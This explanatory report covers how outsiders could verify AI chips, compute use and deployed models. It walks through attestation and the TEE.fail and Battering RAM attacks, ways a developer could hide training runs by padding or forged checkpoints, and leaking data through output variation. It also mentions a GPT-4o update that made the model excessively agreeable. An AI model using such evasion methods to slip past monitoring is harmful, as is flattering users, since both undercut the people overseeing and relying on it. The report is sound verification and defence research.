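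The vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, sometimes because a large customer has asked for a review. According to NCC Group, a security firm that carries out these reviews, each one starts from a threat model, which sets out the attackers the device should withstand. The reviewer examines the code, the vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes before issuing the final reports. IOActive (2026), another approved firm, describes a confidential full report and a short, digitally signed one for publication. When a review's scope covers physical attacks, IOActive recommends reading the RTL (the code that describes the chip's circuits) if possible, measuring what the chip leaks, for example through its power use, and deliberately inducing faults. Reviewers can assess later firmware versions by examining only the changes.

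A S.A.F.E. review does not pass or fail a device. As NCC Group explains, it assures buyers only that someone reviewed the device using a common method. Buyers therefore still have to read the short report to learn which firmware version the reviewer examined, how thoroughly, and which problems remained unfixed. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion standard, released in January 2026, that sets security requirements for particular kinds of device, so reviewers can check a finished product against them.

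One product of this approach is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. A root of trust is the small part of a chip that starts first and on which every later security check depends. NCC Group audited Caliptra's permanent start-up code, the first updatable code that runs after it, and the firmware that stays active during operation, and a short report is public. Because the design is open, a second laboratory could repeat the audit without a vendor's permission. Someone would still have to check that a chip maker had built the published design into its product.

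NVIDIA's own security system is harder for outsiders to study. Its GPU confidential computing mode extends the protected area of a server's processor, the trusted execution environment (TEE), to the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports a scarcity of detailed specifications. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls the system a major step forward, but reports that it encrypts the bulk of the data and not always the accompanying information, such as details of the message queues between the driver and the GPU. Proprietary components limited that paper's analysis. Researchers can evidently find problems without the maker's source code, but they cannot do a complete review without it.

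Even a thorough review covers only the source code that the reviewer read. Someone must also confirm that the firmware file was built from that source, ideally by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, and that the chips in the data centre are running that file. Attestation, described below, addresses the second of these checks.

### Provenance, inspection and sampling

Provenance records trace a chip from factory to server rack through serial numbers, invoices, customs papers and tamper-evident seals. They are easy to check and good at exposing honest mistakes, but weaker against fraud. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes an alleged smuggling ring in Texas that replaced NVIDIA's labels on shipments with the name of a fake company. Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company, over alleged "false declarations"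 about server purchases. Both cases concern the diversion of chips to China, and neither involves a claim of tampering, but false paperwork could also hide a chip that had been altered. An evaluator can make the records more useful by comparing the delivery list with the cryptographic identity of each installed chip, which is much harder to forge than a label.

Physical inspection starts with methods that leave the hardware intact, such as comparing a board with the maker's drawings, X-raying the chip's package, or measuring its power use. To see the circuits themselves, a laboratory has to remove the packaging and strip and photograph the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. The laboratory also needs the maker's layout files or a chip that everyone trusts to compare the photographs with. If it can only compare the samples with one another, it will miss any change that they all share.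 A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, so a laboratory would probably concentrate on the parts that hold keys and control start-up.

The laboratory can't cut open every chip in a fleet, so it has to draw a random sample. The calculation for re-run requests in the previous section applies here too. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, in any fleet much larger than the sample.

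Detecting rare alterations takes far larger samples. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 chips in a fleet of 100,000. A sample of *n* chips misses each altered chip with probability 1 − *n*/100,000, and misses all ten with probability of about (1 − *n*/100,000)¹⁰. Reducing that to 5% takes a sample of about 26,000, more than a quarter of the fleet. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per accelerator, destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million and destroying 26,000 would cost $780 million. An audit could conceivably include destructive testing for $9 million, but hardly for $780 million.

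These figures give the chance of selecting an altered chip for inspection, but the inspector may still miss the alteration. The next table shows the chance of detecting at least one altered chip.

| Chance that inspection recognises an altered chip | 1% altered, 300 sampled | 10 in 100,000 altered, 26,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |

At a recognition rate of 10%, inspecting all 100,000 chips would still give only a 65% chance of finding any of the ten. The table's figures also hold only if each inspection succeeds or fails independently. If the method can't reveal a particular kind of alteration, inspecting more chips won't help. The arithmetic also fails if the company chooses the chips, or if some chips are missing from the inventory, which is one reason for the checks on total computing power in the next section.

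Ten altered chips might do little harm if they only miscalculate occasionally, though they would be hard to distinguish from chips with ordinary faults. It would be far more serious if someone could extract a signing key from them, because many other checks depend on those keys.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a verifier check a chip from a distance, and every chip in a fleet can take part. A typical scheme works as follows:

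1. In the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the root of trust calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it, and stores the hash where later software can't overwrite it. That firmware then hashes the next piece, and so on. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
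3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. Otherwise the operator could save one good report and replay it for years.
4. The chip combines that number with the measurements in a report and signs it, using its secret key or another key that the first one vouches for.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.

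Remote attestation is already in commercial use. NVIDIA offers an attestation service, a service that supplies reference values, and another that reports whether certificates are still valid. Customers can also use Intel's Trust Authority, which verifies the evidence from Intel's own processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns NVIDIA's signed answer. It therefore doesn't provide an independent check of the GPU. NVIDIA also lists a local verifier, which makes customers less dependent on its online service, but they must still trust NVIDIA's keys and reference values.

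NVIDIA overstates what attestation does when it describes it as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The confirmation may be independent of whoever operates the server, but not of NVIDIA, which the verifier has to trust to keep its signing keys secret, build the chip as designed, and approve only sound firmware. Matching measurements show which firmware the chip loaded, but not whether that firmware has flaws. A chip with a silent arithmetic fault could also pass every time.

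Attestation can also raise false alarms. Technicians can repair some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. NVIDIA warned that drivers before version r550.127.05 did not recognise the repair and reported a mismatch. An evaluator who sees a failed attestation should therefore ask for the driver version and repair history before suspecting tampering. The greater danger is probably that operators get used to harmless failures and stop investigating.

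### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the TEEs that many attestation schemes rely on. In the table below, SGX and TDX are Intel's TEE technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Georgia Tech and Purdue |
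| Technologies affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's GPU attestation |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Up to $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system |

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on current servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection uses the processor's TEE as its trust anchor, so breaking that TEE also breaks the GPU's attestation. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, says the attack takes three minutes, with equipment that fits into a 17-inch briefcase and doesn't have to stay connected. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the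 state of permissionless TEEs*, gives 15 minutes. Either is short enough to fit into a maintenance visit. KU Leuven adds that maintenance staff or a government could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, so an inspector who arrives a week later might find nothing wrong.

With a stolen signing key, an attacker can run a program without any protection and still send the verifier a report that passes verification. According to Goodin, NVIDIA's reports were also not tied to the protected session they were supposed to describe, so the researchers could present another GPU's genuine report as their own. They demonstrated their attacks on copies of real services, and The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

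The makers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel did not plan to list the first two attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a mitigation. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs, and promised details later.

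Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) supports them, noting that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks. But Goodin found that NVIDIA's marketing claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations made similarly confusing or false statements. Anyone who relies on a TEE as evidence should look for its limits in the maker's threat model, because the product page may contradict that model.

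Intel told Goodin that protecting memory more fully would involve significant cost trade-offs. For now, Intel points to an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

How much these attacks weaken an evaluation depends on the adversary. Attestation is still useful against a hacker who breaks in over the network, and for catching the wrong firmware when an honest company has loaded it by mistake. According to the forum post, relying on a large cloud provider's guards and locked doors is reasonable for most purposes, which is fair if the customer trusts the provider. But in a full-stack evaluation, the provider or the developer may be the party under suspicion, and whoever owns the building has unlimited time with the server. The AVERI pilot in Google's cloud had the same limitation.

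Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". His team proposes adding a location check to attestation. Intel suggests that owners use platform certificates to identify the platforms they control. An evaluator with access to the site could also match each signed report to a machine in the room, seal the machines, and keep cameras on them for the whole evaluation. That would make it much harder to secretly bring in a briefcase of attack equipment, but it would require a physical check instead of a remote one.

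### The dispute over the H20

Attestation is least useful when the chip maker itself is the suspect. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over its H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting materials. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. These are reasons to ask questions, but neither is evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown functions.

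In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied that its chips contain any of these. It argued that backdoors would help hackers, and that trustworthy products depend on internal testing and "independent validation". It did not name anyone who had validated the H20 or publish any results. In *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, Thubron thought the post was unlikely to convince the Chinese authorities.

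None of the checks above could easily have settled the matter. A review of the RTL and firmware would have been the strongest, but NVIDIA would have had to show its most valuable designs to someone Beijing trusted, since a reviewer chosen by NVIDIA or Washington would have persuaded few people in China. China could cut open H20s itself, and one would be enough because a function in the design would be present in every chip. But recognising that function among billions of transistors is difficult without the design files, so a laboratory that found nothing would have proved little. NVIDIA lists H20 firmware for its confidential computing mode, which includes attestation, but the resulting reports would depend on NVIDIA's own keys and reference values.

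The two sides also had no shared definition of a backdoor. NVIDIA's post distinguishes optional software that the user controls from a switch built into the hardware. Thubron cites experts who say that much of the technology needed for real-time tracking is already in the chips. Both statements could be true. A third party would need a narrower claim to test, such as "With this version of the firmware, no H20 reports its position or accepts a shutdown command from outside unless its owner has switched that function on." Two laboratories, one chosen by each side, could read the firmware under supervision and record what the chips send over a network. A single counterexample would refute the claim, and the laboratories would have to repeat their tests after each firmware update.

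The definition matters more now that NVIDIA, according to The Korea Times, will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. A regulator worried about smuggling might call this compliance, while one worried about foreign control might call it the function NVIDIA had denied.

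## Checking how much computing power was used and for what

Even if every chip in a data centre is genuine and runs approved firmware, the company may be using some of them for a model it has told nobody about. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can do harm without reaching a customer, and tests of the declared model can't reveal a hidden one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, describes how an outsider could look for such a model. It is about agreements between states, so its methods have to work against a government determined to cheat. An evaluator of a single company faces the same four questions, usually with a less capable opponent: whether the company did its declared work in the way it describes, whether that work complies with the rules, whether the company did anything else in its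 declared data centres, and whether it has data centres it didn't declare. Someone who wants to cheat will pick the question that the evaluator checks least well, so strong evidence on three of them gives little assurance if nobody has looked into the fourth.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. Computation on that scale is easier to track than other resources, such as electricity, which has many other uses, and stored code, which takes up very little space. However, the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computation for pre-training, the first stage of training, as a stand-in for a better rule. An ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, but AI safety is not yet understood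 well enough for that.

### A compute account

In compute accounting, the evaluator estimates how much computation the company's chips did and compares it with the work the company declares. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the length of the period and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in useful work.

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an NVIDIA H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. If they run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is:

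100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The company has declared training runs that add up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which leaves 1.1 × 10²⁶ unaccounted for. The gap alone doesn't prove anything, because the company probably also served customers, ran small experiments, repeated failed runs and had some chips out for repair. The evaluator has to find out how much of the gap these explain.

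Unfortunately, the size of the gap depends heavily on the 40%, which was only an assumption.

| Assumed utilisation | Total computation | Left after declared runs of 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | Almost nothing |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

Lowering the assumed utilisation from 40% to 35% reduces the total by about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The five-point change equals nearly four training runs of that size, and an error of 1.3 points is enough to hide one, so totals alone can't rule out such a run.

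A dishonest company could claim a utilisation of 26%, and the evaluator couldn't rule it out. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the engineering, though about 50% is common in training. One of their solutions is to assume that the company did its declared work efficiently, and to make it account for any chip time that efficient work wouldn't have needed. An honest company with slow software would then fail the check, so they suggest offering it technical help. Small errors would remain. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The same variation in the example would be 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or up to about 60% of the EU threshold.

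Chip-hours are a useful unit for this accounting. The example fleet provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation needs about 7 million, the equivalent of 3,200 chips working throughout. To rule out such a run, an evaluator must explain about 97% of the chip-hours. The software that assigns chips to jobs normally logs which chips worked on each job and for how long. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider also has billing records. With these records, the evaluator can measure the speed of each large job by rerunning a short stretch of it, instead of relying on one utilisation figure for the whole fleet. This is probably practical today at a cooperative company, but a company that edits its logs would pass, so the methods below use evidence that is harder to fake.

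### Re-running parts of the training

Developers save checkpoints during training so that they can recover from crashes. Shavit (2023), and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), proposed using these as evidence of how a model came about. As Baker and colleagues describe the approach, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company declares its training code, its data and the order in which the model saw them, and its checkpoints.
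2. The evaluator picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. On chips that it trusts, the evaluator starts from the earlier checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The match may be only approximate, because hardware introduces small random differences.
4. The evaluator runs further tests for records that reproduce correctly but describe training that never took place.

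This would show, for example, that a company had left a dataset out of its declaration. It can't detect undeclared training runs, but it makes the account of declared computing use more reliable.

A company might falsely present parts of two different runs as a single run. Its records would then be wrong only where the parts join. If the run has 1,000 segments, one of which contains the join, an evaluator who re-runs 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend tests that need little computing power, so that an evaluator can apply them to every segment. One test uses the fact that models tend to memorise the data they have seen most recently. If a checkpoint shows no sign of having memorised the data that supposedly came just before it, the record is suspect. The evaluator can also require the data to be in random order, which defeats any forgery that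 needs a carefully arranged sequence.

Padding is a greater threat to the compute account. A company can hide the chip-hours of a secret run by inflating its declared work, for instance by reporting nearly the same job twice or adding calculations whose results the program never uses. Evaluators can search for near-duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be the hardest kind of padding to detect.

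Choi and colleagues have tested some of these defences, and in some experiments the random differences between machines were small compared with the signs of cheating. But the experiments were limited, and Baker and colleagues leave open whether the known tests would stop a new kind of forgery. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because frontier developers now do large runs of this kind. Re-running even 1% of the declared work in the example would also occupy about 640 of the same chips for 90 days, which is more chips than most independent evaluators are likely to own.

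### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most about a training run, because the chips exchange results constantly. But Baker and colleagues point out that engineers would have to modify proprietary connections that carry about a terabyte a second. Connections between servers are slower and more open, but even at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. The taps could therefore keep only a random sample of the data, and nobody has yet worked out how to use such a sample to show that a cluster ran only the declared program.

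*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) avoids this problem by tapping only the cables that join a data centre to the outside world. It builds on earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Under this proposal, all traffic passes through a gateway device, which calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the evaluator, while the company keeps the contents. The evaluator later picks some of the hashes, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility, where a trusted cluster repeats the computation and checks that the declared model produced those answers. The company can't substitute other data, because the hash wouldn't match.

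As with re-running user requests, checking a random sample is enough. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreported 0.1% of its records.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving the data centre unrecorded, but it would not stop the run itself. It would therefore do more against a model the company wanted to use elsewhere than against one that worked entirely inside the data centre. It also depends on guards or cameras to make sure the building has no other connection. The main remaining way for a company to leak information is to hide it in the small random variations of a model's ordinary answers.

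So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, some 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean up network traffic at 100 gigabits a second, which suggests that closing the gap is mostly an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and a government institute or a large developer could afford that now.

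### Power, buildings and staff

A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, so a meter on each server can show whether chips that the company lists as idle were working. These readings are enough to count chip-hours. Estimating the number of operations from electricity use is harder because the energy per operation depends on temperature, clock speed, number format and how often the chip fetches data from memory. During training, chips also often repeat a calculation instead of storing its result, so they perform more operations than the model needs.

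Evaluators could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. Baker and colleagues do not know whether a company could imitate that pattern in fewer chip-hours and use the rest for something else. More crudely, a company could run some machines from a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, though inspectors could check the meter readings against the building's cooling equipment and heat output. Electricity meters and security cameras are ordinary products, but turning their data into a precise account of compute use is still a research problem.

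None of this helps if the company has a data centre that the evaluator doesn't know about. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can reveal large sites, and suppliers' records may point to others. A government or company could hide its sites by building underground or by spreading the work over many small ones. Baker and colleagues put more trust in tracking a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, which could work even if the sites are small. They acknowledge that this would be difficult for chips already in use, because someone would have to find out where they are and who owns them.

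Staff are the source of information that evaluators could use soonest. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and a secret project of that size would be hard to hide from all the other staff. They suggest that employees regularly visit an office run by the evaluator, and that every visit last equally long so that the employer can't tell who reported something. A small, loyal team could still keep a secret, and such a team can be smaller when AI systems do more of the work.

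### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The account also omits chips that have been smuggled abroad. An evaluator can check a chip's location by sending it a random number from a server whose position is known and timing how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Relaying the message through another machine adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look close. But a smuggler who had extracted the chip's signing key could answer from a different machine in the approved country, and researchers extracted such keys from server processors in 2025. The smuggler could also keep the chip offline, though the missing replies would give the evaluator a reason to investigate. Even a perfect location check would not show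 what the chip was computing.

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of check on advanced chips sold abroad, but accounts differ on what would be mandatory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from a House committee that supports the bill, describes location verification as mandatory. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 without making location tracking or remote shut-off compulsory.

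*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text from the committee's version that supports ZDNet Korea's account. Exported chips would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them, but it could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. This objection seems right, and it applies to every kind of site inspection in an audit.

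People also disagree about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since claimed that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats this claim from MIT Technology Review and adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. A published trial in which a paid team tried to smuggle chips past the check would be much better evidence than either statement.

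The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each passed a version of the defence bill. Rehman expects the final text in December, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain after the midterm elections. In the version that Rehman quotes, the requirement covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would give an evaluator little help with an American company's data centres in the United States.

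### Guarantees beside or inside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a family of proposals in which a secure device sits beside an accelerator, or in a sealed enclosure around a whole server, and examines the data going in and out. The device could report any work that differs from what the company declared. In stronger versions, it would also block work that broke an agreed rule, such as a training run above a certain size without approval.

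A similar function could be built into the chip itself. In addition to remote attestation, which shows which firmware a chip has loaded, the chip would sign a certificate for each job, recording the code and data behind the result. It would keep a secure count of its certificates so that the company couldn't delete one unnoticed. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that does a limited version of this.

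A company could evade such devices by breaking into the enclosure, disguising forbidden work as permitted work, or using older chips that have no such device. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined attacker. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. Makers of separate devices, by contrast, can put security before speed, and companies could add some of these devices to existing machines. The strongest versions would require redesigning the hardware around the chip. Cankaya and colleagues still list tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed solutions, so an evaluator can't count on having them in an audit today.

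### Secrecy, surveillance and cost

Developers can reasonably object that these checks expose their most valuable property, since nobody can re-run training without the weights, the code and the data. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that both sides guard. The evaluator supplies and secures the chips, while the company controls the room around them and makes sure that only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", gets out. At the network gateway, an optical splitter provides similar protection by giving the company a copy of everything that goes to the evaluator. These measures protect weights and code well, but they protect users less well. The gateway scheme works only if the company stores the full contents of the traffic for as long as the agreement requires, so a company that would normally delete its customers' conversations would have to keep them.

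Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. The danger is greatest with devices that can block work, because whoever controls the approvals could shut down a rival's data centre. They suggest requiring several parties to agree before anything is blocked, or letting the evaluator see requests for approval but not refuse them. Limiting the checks to work that uses thousands of chips also exempts most universities and small firms. This limit will become harder to maintain, since better chips and algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. Baker and colleagues would rather keep monitoring the frontier than extend the checks to ever smaller users, and use the time this gains to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

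The cost depends mostly on how small a hidden run the evaluator has to find. Replacing the example's 100,000 chips with more secure ones would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, and Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for 4 million chips at $120 billion. One sensor for every chip would be cheaper but would still mean making and installing millions of devices across the industry. One sensor per rack would cost far less but leave a wider margin of error, which could easily hide a run of 10²⁵ operations, or 3% of the example's chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost a third of the chip-hours, so job logs, rack meters and staff interviews would be much more likely to reveal it.

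## Checking the serving software and whether the tested model is the one in use

A company can account for every chip-hour and still give its users something different from what the evaluator tested, often unintentionally. The software that serves a model includes a compiler, numerical code, an inference engine, a router and many settings. Changing any of them can alter the model's answers while the weights file, and therefore its hash, stays the same.

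### How the same weights give different answers

Some of the variation comes from rounding. Processors keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In an inference engine, the order depends on the type of chip, the numerical code, and how many other users' requests are in the same batch. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

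*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on Qwen-3-235B, a publicly downloadable model. Researchers gave it the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. Special numerical code can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, but large services often mix several kinds of chip.

Companies also deliberately change how a model behaves. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory they need to about a quarter. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks a less probable token. A new system prompt or routing rule can have a larger effect than either. When Moonshot AI compared companies that serve its open-weight model Kimi K2, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's reference version on a rough measure of how the model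 calls tools.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made answers from its Claude models worse, and the company's tests did not detect them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

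The first fault, which began on 5 August, initially misrouted 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, sending them to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

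On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a second fault by misconfiguring its TPU servers. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight, but only on Anthropic's own service.

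The third fault involved a compiler. Before choosing a token, Anthropic's software discards the least probable candidates. On TPUs, the model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but Google's XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Parts of the program therefore ranked different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes discarded the best one. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

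In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company then switched to an exact method. It does not report what share of traffic the second or third fault affected.

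Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried the changes on a small group. Anthropic says this wasn't enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may barely move. The evaluations were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints eventually prompted the investigation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service.

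These figures all come from Anthropic, and the post-mortem covers answer quality but doesn't report whether refusals of harmful requests changed. The three faults still show why matching hashes aren't enough, since none of them changed the weights. Results from one cloud service may also not hold for another. At the initial rate of 0.8%, 300 independent requests to Anthropic's service had a 91% chance of including a misrouted one. On Vertex AI, the chance was about 0.1%. Requests from a single account would have had a lower chance than 91%, because routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. An evaluator should therefore spread requests over many accounts and every platform that the claim covers.

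Public notices were less precise. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's first description of the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of requests, with more impact from 29 August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log, marks the faults resolved on 17 September, but the post-mortem dates the routing fix on Bedrock to 18 September. An evaluator would need a change log that records each platform separately.

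### Signed builds, reproducible builds and change logs

Software engineers already have ways to establish which program is running. In a signed build, the company's build system signs each finished program with a secret key, and servers run only programs with a valid signature. The signature shows that someone with the key approved the program and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show which source code the program was built from.

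A reproducible build lets an evaluator check that the serving software matches its source code. Compiling the same source with the same tools should produce a bit-for-bit identical file. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a different compiler or library version produces a different file. Engineers therefore keep a lockfile that lists the exact version of every library, and they check each download against a hash. This also protects against attackers who upload malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones.

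An evaluator could check the inference engine the same way as firmware, by rebuilding it and using remote attestation. This would be good evidence against tampering but not against accidental bugs. A faithful rebuild of Anthropic's software would have reproduced the compiler fault too.

The evaluator also needs a reliable record of what changed and when. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, prompt template, scoring rules and software. The agency that awards the grants would put this list in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can change old entries unnoticed. An AI company could do the same without publishing its prompts or weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system that enforces such a list. At start-up, the system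 checks the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) against approved hashes and loads the model only if they all match.

Companies' published version names are a poor substitute for checking which model is in use. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's public name stayed the same throughout, so researchers couldn't tell whether their earlier results still applied.

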